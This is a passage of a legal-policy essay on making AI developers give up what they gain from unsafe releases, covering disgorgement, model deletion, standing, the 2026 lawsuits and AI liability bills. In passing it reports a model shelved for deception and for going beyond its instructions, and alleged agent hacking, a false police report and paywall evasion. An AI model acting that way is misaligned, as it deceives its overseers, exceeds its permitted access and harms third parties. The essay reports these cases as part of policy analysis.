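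That assumption fails when a company could not have made its sales lawfully. EPA gives the example of a company selling the pesticide DDT on the black market. EPA calls such gains an "illegal competitive advantage", while NEWMOA's *EcBen and BEN Model 2021* (2022), a presentation by an association of state environmental officials, calls them wrongful profits. EPA asked for comments on whether a computer model could calculate these gains, and the broad consensus was that this was not feasible. EPA handles these cases individually.

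For the hypothetical release, BEN would count the $300 million that the developer saved on the safeguard but not the $1.7 billion from launching early.

### What an earlier launch is worth

EPA's basic method still applies to an early launch. The company's gain is the difference between the present value of its payments and receipts with the safeguard and without it. The extra work is predicting the receipts.

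If customers would have waited, the model would have earned the same $8 billion after running costs, but four months later. The early launch is then worth only four months' return on that money, or about $360 million at 15% a year. If competitors' models would instead have made the developer's model obsolete on the same date whenever it was launched, a four-month delay would have permanently lost four months of sales, worth $1.7 billion in the example. The gain is larger still if launching early also wins customers who stay for years.

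The second assumption is probably more accurate for most releases, because new AI models replace old ones so quickly. But whether $360 million or $1.7 billion is the right figure depends on what competitors and customers would have done, and a developer's lawyers could make a reasonable case for either.

OpenAI voluntarily accepted a delay of this kind in September 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. The model would have been a valuable product. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that observers expected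 a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

The cost of the delay is uncertain because it depends on how much the new model would have raised revenue. OpenAI ended September with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, or $4.2 billion a month. If the model would have raised revenue by 5%, each month without it cost OpenAI roughly $210 million in sales. An increase of 20% would put the loss at about $830 million a month. OpenAI would have spent some of this on computing power, and a subscriber who switched from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 at the same price would have added no revenue.

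Even with all of a company's records, a court would struggle to determine from past sales how much the company gained from any one model. OpenAI's revenue, for example, grew by almost 50% in the third quarter, and Dina's article attributes the growth to new models, large price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents.

The best evidence of the gain would probably be the forecast managers had when they chose the launch date. This forecast is also the right measure for deterrence, because managers respond to the profit they expect. The memo on DuPont's 1984 meeting provided similar evidence by recording the cost of the incinerator. But once developers know courts will read such forecasts, they may write lower ones or stop writing them down.

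The gain from releasing GPT-6.1 could also have been negative. Businesses might have cancelled their contracts after a deceptive agent caused them trouble, and OpenAI may have considered that risk. When a release would lose money, disgorgement adds nothing because the company already has a financial reason to wait. Disgorgement is useful when the danger falls mainly on people who are not customers.

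### Making a developer delete its model

An authority can avoid valuing the gain by ordering the developer to destroy what it gained. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has done this since 2019, when it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete the data it had collected from consumers and any algorithms derived from that data. Lawyers call this remedy model deletion or "algorithmic disgorgement".

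The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had turned on face recognition for most users without asking and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. According to the JOLT Digest, the company had combined users' photos with public datasets to train face recognition software, which it marketed to businesses and governments. The 2021 settlement gave Everalbum 90 days to delete every model developed even partly from the improperly obtained data. The law firm Mintz (2024) writes that the company, by then called Paravision, confirmed the deletion in a report to the FTC in January 2022.

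Everalbum probably lost little. A Paravision representative told Biometric Update that the company's latest model, released in September 2020, used no data from Ever's users. The order therefore required the company to delete software it had already replaced. The settlement included no monetary penalty, according to LexBlog, so Everalbum also kept whatever it had earned from the old models.

In 2022 the FTC settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo over data collected from children. The companies had to pay $1.5 million and delete the data and any models built with it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) observes that the order covered algorithms even though they were not the real issue in the case. If the companies had no valuable models, the requirement to delete models took nothing of value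 from them.

The FTC went further with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which it accused of using face recognition unfairly in its stores. Rite Aid had to delete models derived from the data it had gathered, and tell other companies that had received the data to do the same. Part of the wrong was how Rite Aid used the software, which an outside supplier had provided. Deleting models trained on Rite Aid's data would not necessarily destroy that software or cost Rite Aid much.

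An order to delete a model could make a large AI developer lose far more or far less than it gained. Suppose an authority discovers the missing safeguard four months after the hypothetical release and orders the developer to delete the model. If the developer has a safe version ready by then, it loses almost nothing and keeps the $1.7 billion it earned by launching early. If it has no replacement, it loses the remaining $6.3 billion, more than three times what it gained. The loss depends on how quickly the developer can rebuild, which gives large companies an advantage over small ones.

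In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that model deletion is not really disgorgement, partly because it affects future profits but not past ones. He also criticizes what he calls a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a company must delete a whole model if any of its training data was unlawful. If a language model was trained on an enormous collection of text, the unlawful part may have contributed very little. He proposes considering how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data, how culpable the company was, and whether a lesser remedy would do. In a 2025 review for Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, law professor Margot Kaminski replies that this test would bring back the valuation problems that deletion helps to avoid.

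The test would be little help with a missing safeguard anyway, since all the training data might be lawful. Kaminski also reviews an article by Christina Lee, who compares orders against harmful uses of AI with product recalls. A recall does not require proof of wrongdoing, and it can begin with a warning or a repair before it ends sales altogether. For the hypothetical model, the repair would be to add the safeguard. That would spare hospitals and businesses that had built their own systems on the model, whereas deletion would punish them for the developer's choice. But a recall takes back none of the profit from the four months before it, so a developer that expected no harsher penalty would still gain by launching early.

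The FTC may be moving away from deletion. In *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, Hughes and Whitford (2026) report that Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference in March that people view deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures".

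## Harm spread over many people, and who may sue for the gain

A court can take a developer's gain only if someone has the right to claim it. Compensatory damages go to victims, but the victims of an AI system may be hard to identify, and if the harm is spread thinly or widely enough, few of them will have the motive or the means to sue.

### Small, hidden and future losses

Suppose the near miss in the hypothetical release is a fault that makes AI agents send payments to the wrong accounts. The fault costs 4,000 businesses $5,000 each and 4 million people $20 each, for a total of $100 million. If a lawsuit costs $1,000, only the businesses will sue. They will recover $20 million, and the developer will never pay for the other $80 million.

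In a class action, one person sues on behalf of everyone with a similar claim, which could make the $80 million worth pursuing. But many companies' terms of service require customers to take disputes to private arbitration individually. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court enforced such a clause against a couple who wanted to bring a class action over a $30.22 charge. People who never used the model have not agreed to any terms, but a judge may still refuse to treat them as a class if each person's loss would need separate evidence.

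Small claims would be hard to prove even if suing were free. Suppose the careless release of a model raises online frauds in a city from 100 a year to 130. Without more evidence about individual cases, the chance that the model caused any particular fraud is 30 in 130, or about 23%. Civil courts normally ask whether the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused the loss, so all 130 victims would lose their claims and the developer would pay nothing for the 30 extra frauds. If the number rose to 210 instead, the chance would be 52% and all 210 victims could win, including the 100 whom criminals would have defrauded anyway.

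Some people do not yet know they are victims. If an AI agent copies a hospital's records, criminals may wait years before using them to commit fraud, and by then a patient may be unable to trace the fraud to the agent.

Most unsafe releases would have no victims. The expected harm of $10.01 billion, spread over the roughly 345 million people in the United States, would come to about $29 each. No court would award anyone that $29, because compensatory damages cover actual losses, not risks that never caused harm.

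### Claiming the gain without proving each loss

Disgorgement would avoid many of these problems. The developer gained $2 billion by leaving out the safeguard, whether doing so harmed 4,000 people, 4 million or none. A court would not have to value each loss or decide which frauds the model caused.

In the Supreme Court's *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch collected cases in which people claimed someone else's gain without having lost money themselves. A Kentucky man opened a cave to tourists, although about a third of it lay under his neighbor's land. The neighbor could not enter the cave from his own property, but the court gave him a third of the profits. In Virginia, a mining company had the right to carry coal across a man's land from only one tract, but it used its railroad there to carry coal from others too. The man admitted he had suffered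 almost no damage, yet he received $500 for the benefit the company had taken.

In both cases, the defendant had used the claimant's land without permission. A developer that leaves out a safeguard may not have used anything that belongs to the people it endangers. Under the traditional rule that Gorsuch applied, a claimant must have "suffered an interference with protected interests," and tort law rarely protects people from danger alone. The Restatement's general rule on profits from such interference also requires the interference to be conscious. Managers who knew they were omitting a necessary safeguard might meet that condition, but the claimant would still have to name a right of their own that the managers had violated.

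Even if everyone had a right not to be endangered, it would still be unclear who should collect the gain. The $2 billion divided among 345 million Americans comes to less than $6 each, so claims to the gain could be as small as claims for loss. If any one person could claim the whole $2 billion instead, the next claimant could demand it again. A public authority can avoid both problems by suing once on everyone's behalf.

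### Private claims in federal court

A plaintiff needs standing to sue in a US federal court, and standing requires a concrete injury. The Supreme Court applied this requirement strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the period the lawsuit covered. The Court let those people claim damages for TransUnion's careless procedures but rejected the claims of the other 6,332, whose reports stayed in the company's files. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared an unsent report to a defamatory letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer.

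The 6,332 people argued that a business might one day have seen the false label. The Court replied that a risk of future harm can justify an injunction, an order to stop doing something, if the harm is imminent and substantial enough, but that the risk alone cannot support a claim for damages. The Court left open whether emotional harm from knowing about a risk would be a concrete injury.

Someone who was exposed to a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe but not harmed would therefore have no claim for damages in federal court. Asking for the developer's gain instead would not be enough to fix this, because a plaintiff must have standing for each remedy.

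An earlier decision, *In re Facebook, Inc. Internet Tracking Litigation* (2020), gave some plaintiffs a way around this. Facebook had been recording its users' visits to other websites after they logged out. The users alleged that Facebook profited from this information by selling advertising, but they could not easily show that they had lost money. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let them sue anyway. It reasoned that California law gives people a stake in profits unjustly earned from their personal information, so Facebook had injured the users by keeping those profits. The court decided only that the case could go ahead, and Facebook later settled it for $90 million.

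The decision came a year before *TransUnion*, so a defendant could argue that a claim to profits is no longer a concrete injury by itself. The users could reasonably reply that courts applying *TransUnion* consider whether an injury resembles one that American courts have traditionally recognized, and that the Supreme Court in *Sripetch* traced disgorgement without financial loss back through a long line of cases. But *Sripetch* did not concern standing, and those cases mostly involved someone's property.

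The Facebook decision would help people whose data a developer had misused more than people the developer had endangered. Someone whose private messages ended up in a model's training data might claim part of the profit from those messages, but that profit would be unrelated to the missing safeguard.

*TransUnion* does not bind state courts, because its rule comes from the part of the federal Constitution that governs federal courts. Justice Clarence Thomas noted in dissent that some plaintiffs might now be able to sue only in state courts. Anyone with a new kind of claim over AI risk therefore has a strong reason to file in state court first.

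### What federal agencies may take

A federal agency can sue without having been injured itself, but it can take a company's gain only if a statute allows it, and that may depend on a few words in the statute.

Since 2002, the SEC's statute has let it seek "any equitable relief" for the benefit of investors. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that this includes disgorgement. But the Court required the SEC to seek the money for victims, and the agency had often sent it to the US Treasury instead. Six months later, Congress expressly added disgorgement to the SEC's powers. The SEC now argues that the newer provision lets it keep the money for the government and does not require it to connect the profits to particular victims.

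*Sripetch* did not settle that argument. Foley's *Supreme Court Unanimously Upholds SEC Disgorgement Powers in Sripetch v. SEC* (2026) describes the point about financial loss as the opinion's only clear holding. The Court also left open whether the SEC may take profits when it cannot feasibly pay them to investors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, worried that the SEC might seek disgorgement for violations that infringe no investor's rights. Gorsuch set that question aside because Sripetch had not denied violating his investors' rights. Thomas, writing separately, argued that defendants should have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks disgorgement.

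The SEC could act against an AI developer that lied to investors about its safeguards, and might claim whatever the company gained by selling shares at an inflated price. It would find it much harder to claim the profit from an early launch, because it would have to show that the profit came from misleading investors. People whom the model endangered are not victims of securities fraud unless they also bought the shares.

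The FTC has less power to take profits. Its statute lets it ask a court for a "permanent injunction," and for decades it used that power to recover money too. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ended this practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), holding that a power to grant injunctions does not include a power to order restitution or disgorgement. The FTC had won a $1.27 billion order in that case against companies run by Scott Tucker, a payday lender who misled borrowers about what they would owe. The FTC can still recover money by a slower route, such as winning an administrative case before going to court. But that money is meant to redress consumers' injuries, so this route offers little when no consumer has been injured.

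In October 2026 the FTC formally demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), which cites Axios. If the FTC found a violation, it could ask a court to stop the practice, but after *AMG* it could not use that request to claim the companies' profits.

The largest attempt at disgorgement also failed because of a statute's wording. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2005), the US Justice Department sought $280 billion from cigarette companies under federal racketeering law. It accused them of deceiving the public for decades about smoking, and calculated the sum from their sales to people who had become addicted when young. The statute lets courts "prevent and restrain" violations. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held by two votes to one that this covers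 only orders aimed at future violations, and that disgorgement does not qualify because it is based on past gains.

The government had argued that taking the companies' gains would discourage future violations by making them unprofitable. Huang quotes the court's admission that this might be true, and cites the case as an example of judges finding disgorgement too harsh. But the court's main objection concerned its legal powers, because it reasoned that if a general deterrent effect were enough, the statute would allow almost any painful remedy. Deterrence may therefore be a good reason for a legislature to authorize disgorgement, but it may not persuade a court that the legislature has already done so.

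### The November 2026 suit in California

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in state court. The plaintiffs in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) are the Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They asked for an injunction to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

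Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The nonprofits also argue that the companies have created a public nuisance, which is conduct that interferes with the health or comfort of a whole community. They allege that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, filed a false report with the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. Each incident probably cost its victim little, so compensatory damages for any one of them would be small.

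Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs also quote Anthropic's warning to investors that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That warning supports their request for an injunction, because courts traditionally grant one when money paid later would be an inadequate remedy.

California's unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the state's supreme court accepted a similar injury from a doctors' group that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), by contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an organization cannot gain standing in federal court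 just by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions.

Diverting resources may give the nonprofits standing to sue, but it does not entitle them to the companies' profits. *Korea Supply*, the case about the lost radar contract, lets private plaintiffs recover only what the defendant took from them. The nonprofits spent their money on staff and other costs, and none of it went to the AI companies, so restitution would give them nothing.

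The Supreme Court of California also had practical reasons for this limit. If one plaintiff could collect all the profits, a defendant might have to pay them again to the next plaintiff. Plaintiffs could also use the statute to avoid proving the elements of a tort. The court let Korea Supply pursue a separate tort claim for the commission it had lost, but that kind of claim requires a loss.

Customers have a stronger claim because their money went to the developer. A subscriber who paid because of a false claim about safety could seek a partial refund. But a court would normally deduct the value of the service the subscriber received, so the refund could be much smaller than the developer's gain from skipping the safeguard.

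An injunction would not require the companies to repay anything, though it could still cost them a great deal in future sales. A freeze on all five would also weaken the incentive to race, because none could gain an advantage by releasing a model first. However, it would stop safe and useful models along with dangerous ones.

### State attorneys general

California has relaxed the *Korea Supply* limit for its attorney general. Since January 2024, Assembly Bill 1366 has allowed the attorney general to seek disgorgement in unfair competition cases. The money goes into a state fund for victims of consumer fraud, so no individual needs to have a claim to it.

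The attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, within days of the nonprofits' suits. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the state accused the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk. The new power could matter for allegations like these.

Eight states sued OpenAI in October, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Florida had sued in June, and in September it asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then announced that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more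 safeguards. The pause is some evidence that a lawsuit can change a developer's behavior before anyone pays anything, although OpenAI may have had other reasons for it.

The Florida Department of Legal Affairs accuses OpenAI of neglecting safety to increase its market value. Florida also wants the court to find that the company breached its duty of care to consumers and created a public nuisance, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. An allegation about why a company took a risk does not by itself create a right to what the company earned, but it may help a state that has such a right, because the same documents could show both the motive and the expected profit.

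Public nuisance law can also make a defendant pay what it would cost to remove a danger. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to deal with lead paint in old houses, so that officials could remove it before it poisoned more children. A similar order might make an AI developer pay hospitals and power companies to repair weaknesses that its released model could exploit. The award would depend on the cost of those repairs, so it could be far more or far less than the developer's gain.

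### Negligence in English law

English law would be even less helpful to someone who claimed a developer's gain for negligence, because negligence requires actual damage. In *Rothwell v Chemical and Insulating Co* (2007), workers whose employers had carelessly exposed them to asbestos developed harmless scarring around their lungs. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected their claims because neither the scarring nor the risk of future disease nor their anxiety about it counted as damage.

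English law has no established right to disgorgement in negligence, though courts award claimants the wrongdoer's gain for some other wrongs, such as the misuse of property. In *Attorney General v Blake* (2000), the House of Lords made a former spy give up money from a memoir he had published in breach of contract. Huang notes that this sudden acceptance of disgorgement for breach of contract fed a debate in the United States. But in *Devenish Nutrition v Sanofi-Aventis* (2008), the Court of Appeal refused to extend the remedy to a company that had bought vitamins from a price-fixing cartel. In 1997 the Law Commission, an official law reform body, had proposed wider gain-based awards, but only for deliberate and outrageous wrongs.

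In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued Google on behalf of more than 4 million iPhone users whom it had allegedly tracked without consent. He suggested damages of £750 each, about £3 billion in total. The UK Supreme Court stopped the claim because he did not intend to prove that each user had suffered financial loss or distress.

The Supreme Court of Canada dealt more directly with liability for a risk without proof that it had injured anyone in *Atlantic Lottery Corp. v. Babstock* (2020). People who had played video gambling machines claimed the operator's profits, alleging that it had negligently failed to warn them about addiction. They did not try to prove that any of them had become addicted or lost money. The court rejected the claim because negligence is not a wrong unless it causes damage, and a court can order disgorgement only if a wrong has occurred.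 By that reasoning, a court could not order a developer to give up its profits from a careless AI release that harmed no one.

### Taking the gain before anyone is hurt

Suppose an employee reveals, before anything has gone wrong, that the hypothetical developer left out its safeguard. In the United States, a member of the public could not obtain the $2 billion. A federal court would require a concrete injury, and a California court applying the unfair competition law would order the developer to return only what it had taken from that person. The SEC and the FTC could act if the developer had deceived investors or customers, but neither could readily claim the profit from launching early.

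California's attorney general would have the best chance of recovering the developer's profit, because a public enforcer does not have to show that anyone lost money. The state would still have to prove that the release was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. That would be easiest if the developer had broken another law or falsely claimed to use the safeguard. Otherwise the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that the danger alone made the release unfair. That would be an ambitious use of the law, which is usually applied when customers or competitors have been cheated. The judge would then have to decide how much of the profit came from leaving out the safeguard.

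Even a complete victory might not deter the developer, who would still profit on average if the state missed some omissions. But California's attorney general can also ask for civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation of the unfair competition law. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial court had imposed $1,250 for each violation, and the appeals court left roughly 240,000 violations in place.

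If the AI developer had falsely told 800,000 Californians that its model had the safeguard, and the court counted each statement as a violation, the maximum penalty would be another $2 billion. If the state discovered half of such cases, the total of $4 billion would be just enough to cancel the expected gain from omitting the safeguard. Courts consider how serious the conduct was and what the defendant can afford, so they might impose much less. The state would also have far fewer violations to count if the developer had made no promises about the safeguard.

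## The remedies in AI laws and bills

Legislators have proposed damages for harm and enacted capped penalties for breaking safety rules, but none of the main AI laws and bills bases what a developer must pay on what it gained. California's attorney general would therefore have to use a general consumer protection law to claim the hypothetical developer's profit.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Measure | Claimant | Cap |
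|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | Introduced September 2025 | Harm from a defective AI product | Harm | Victims, federal and state attorneys general | None known |
| CLAIM Act (US House) | Draft, October 2026 | Harm to third parties | Harm | People harmed | None known |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US Senate) | Introduced about October 1, 2026 | Hacking by an AI agent | Harm, plus criminal punishment | Attorneys general, probably victims | None known |
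| ARCH Act (for US states) | Model bill, July 2026 | Catastrophic harm | Harm, plus civil penalties | Victims, state attorney general | $5 million per violation for most penalties, none for damages |
| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | Breach of safety and reporting duties | Civil penalty | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect January 2027 | Breach of similar duties | Civil penalty | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
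| EU AI Act | Fines for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Breach of safety duties | Fine | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In early August 2026, the only enacted law listed in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) covered sexual images published without consent. Congress does not appear to have passed any of the liability bills since then.

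### Bills that would charge for harm

The AI LEAD Act, sponsored by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would apply product liability, the law on defective goods, to AI. Hawley compares an AI system to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). A toymaker can usually pay for one child's injury, and the parents chose to buy the toy, but an AI company may be unable to pay for the harm from a catastrophe, and the victims may not have chosen to use its product.

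The Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary of the Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act lists the grounds for suing a developer, such as a defective design or a failure to warn, but mentions neither restitution nor disgorgement. The bill would also cover lawsuits over harm that happened before it became law, which might compensate those victims but could not deter what the developer had already done.

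If the developer were insolvent, victims could make a company that had used the model pay in its place. That company could then seek reimbursement from the developer but would recover little. After the hypothetical catastrophe, a hospital or bank could in principle owe much of the remaining $950 billion. The threat of this liability might lead customers to demand safer models, but few of them could check whether a developer had left out a safeguard.

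Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is meant to help third parties, who are least able to protect themselves by refusing to buy. Wu (2026) reported on October 7 in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for them to sue when a developer's agents cause harm. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, they would sue for damages, so the award would still be based on the victim's loss.

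The strictest of these proposals is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, wrote it for state legislators to adopt. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models would be strictly liable if a model caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths;
- serious injury or illness to at least 500 people;
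- more than $1 billion of property damage;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the power grid.

Deaths, injuries and property damage would count if together they reached these totals over 12 months, so many small losses could trigger liability. Victims could sue as a class, and developers could not force them into arbitration. These clauses would make it easier to sue over diffuse harm, though victims would still have to show that the model caused the harm.

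The bill would do little to deter the hypothetical developer. The near miss falls well below the property threshold, so strict liability would not apply unless the incident also disrupted critical infrastructure. The catastrophe would trigger strict liability, but the developer would still expect to pay at most $0.5 billion.

Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only the developer has access to the evidence. That is a good reason to hold a company strictly liable if it can afford to pay. But the institute also argues that no victim, customer or insurer could absorb a catastrophic loss, and its bill does not require developers to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets. Strict liability would therefore apply only to the accidents that developers are least able to pay for, while ordinary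 negligence law would still govern the smaller and more likely ones.

The ARCH Act has no restitution or disgorgement clause. It would let a state attorney general seek civil penalties, an injunction and "other appropriate relief". A court might read that last phrase as including disgorgement, as the U.S. Supreme Court did with the SEC's power to seek "any equitable relief", but the attorney general would still have to wait for a catastrophe.

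The penalties could be a stronger deterrent, because the $5 million limit per violation does not apply to disruption of critical infrastructure. If the near miss shut down part of the banking system, a court could in theory impose the $20 billion or more needed to deter the unsafe release. However, the bill gives no formula for the amount. It also leaves unclear what would count as a "violation", since the section on strict liability does not forbid anything.

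A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by copies and adapted versions. This would give a large company a reason to keep its weights private. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) lists the loss of open-source models among the main objections to strict liability. The bill covers only developers that have used more than about 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, so a small group that removed a safeguard from the published model would probably escape it. The original developer would still be liable for any foreseeable catastrophe the group's version caused.

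The Future of Life Institute's companion *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would treat these models as products and let victims recover damages from companies throughout the supply chain. The ARCH Act, by contrast, exempts customers and other companies that had no control over how the developer built the model.

### The hacking bill

Hawley and a Democratic senator, Chris Murphy, have proposed civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Hawley had first announced a bill against "reckless" design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The version described by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, is stricter: a developer would be liable if it failed to use reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that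 its agent could hack. The "should have known" standard would give developers less reason to avoid testing.

Attorneys general could also act against attempted hacking, so they would not always have to wait for damage. Murphy says executives could go to prison. That threat could deter managers who expect to leave before any civil judgment, and it does not depend on how much the company owns.

The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, which already makes convicted offenders forfeit the proceeds of their crimes. This forfeiture is the closest any of the federal proposals comes to disgorgement. But a developer usually earns nothing when its agent breaks into someone else's computer. It profits by releasing the agent early or without a safeguard, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that this profit was the proceeds of hacking.

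### Penalties that do not wait for harm

Laws in California, New York and Illinois apply before anyone is hurt. All three require developers of the most advanced models to publish information about their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents (KPMG, 2026). Illinois enacted its law in mid-2026, modeling it on the other two and adding some requirements.

New York's legislature originally passed a much stronger bill, which would have barred the release of models posing certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations, according to CCIA, a technology trade group. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

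An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, capped penalties for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations at 30%. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale accidents. If they do not, the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover (total sales) or €15 million, whichever is higher.

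The table compares these maximums with the $2 billion gain in the hypothetical release. It assumes that the developer's annual turnover is $20 billion and that training the model took $3 billion of computing power.

| Penalty | Maximum | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| California law, one violation | $1 million | 0.05% |
| New York law, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.15% |
| New York bill as first passed, repeat violation | $30 million | 1.5% |
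| California's vetoed bill, first violation | $300 million | 15% |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 30% |

None of these penalties would make the omission unprofitable, even if the authorities discovered every case. Launching four months early earns the developer about $14 million a day after running costs, so less than two hours' earnings would cover California's maximum penalty for one violation.

The American laws also let the developer set much of the standard it must meet. In California, the hypothetical developer would be in violation if it had promised the safeguard in its published safety framework and then left it out, but might not be if the framework had never mentioned it. A violation could be useful to the state mainly as the basis for a claim under California's unfair competition law, which generally treats a breach of another statute as unlawful. The attorney general might use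 a $1 million violation to seek a much larger sum in disgorgement.

A federal draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 combines both approaches. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), it would make developers liable for harm and fine them at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in federal safety evaluations. Over four months, the minimum fine would total about $120 million, or 6% of the hypothetical gain. Because it is charged daily, the fine does grow with the time the developer saves, but refusing an evaluation is a different wrong from leaving out a safeguard.

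Trahan has also worked on a draft bill that would require large developers to follow their own plans for catastrophic risks and submit to outside audits, or face civil penalties and injunctions (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, dated July 22, treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). California's definition counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The broader definition would help an authority learn about near misses.

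These federal drafts could become more important if the federal government limits states' power to regulate AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

### Whether a turnover-based fine takes the gain

A fine based on turnover is not a gain-based remedy, because turnover includes sales that had nothing to do with the wrong. A company with $400 billion of sales could face a $12 billion fine for an omission that saved it $100 million. A startup with almost no sales might add billions to its value by launching early, but its maximum fine would be €15 million.

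The percentage is also small compared with what an early launch can earn. Three percent of a year's turnover is about 11 days' sales. For the maximum fine to reach $2 billion, the hypothetical developer would need turnover of about $67 billion. If the Commission discovered only half of such omissions, the fine would have to be $4 billion, which would require turnover of about $133 billion.

Timing is another difference. The AI Act refers to turnover in the "preceding financial year", and in European competition law similar wording means the year before the authority's decision. If courts read the AI Act the same way, the maximum fine would depend on the company's turnover after the wrong, rising if sales grew and falling if customers left after a scandal.

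Turnover has a large practical advantage. It appears in the accounts even when a company is losing money, and the Commission does not have to estimate what a safe version of the system would have earned.

The 3% is a maximum, whatever adjustments the Commission makes. When it sets a fine, it must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and it could also consider the developer's profit. In competition cases, the Commission's guidelines call for raising a fine above the company's improper gain where it can estimate that gain, and the AI Act directs national authorities to take financial benefits into account when they fine other kinds of breaches.

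European law on insider dealing and market manipulation offers a better model. EU countries must let regulators impose fines of at least three times the profit from the wrong, where regulators can determine that profit. For the hypothetical release, three times the profit would be $6 billion, which leaves a margin for omissions that go undiscovered. The law also provides for maximum fines for companies based on turnover, which would be useful when the profit was too hard to measure.

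### The dispute over limiting liability

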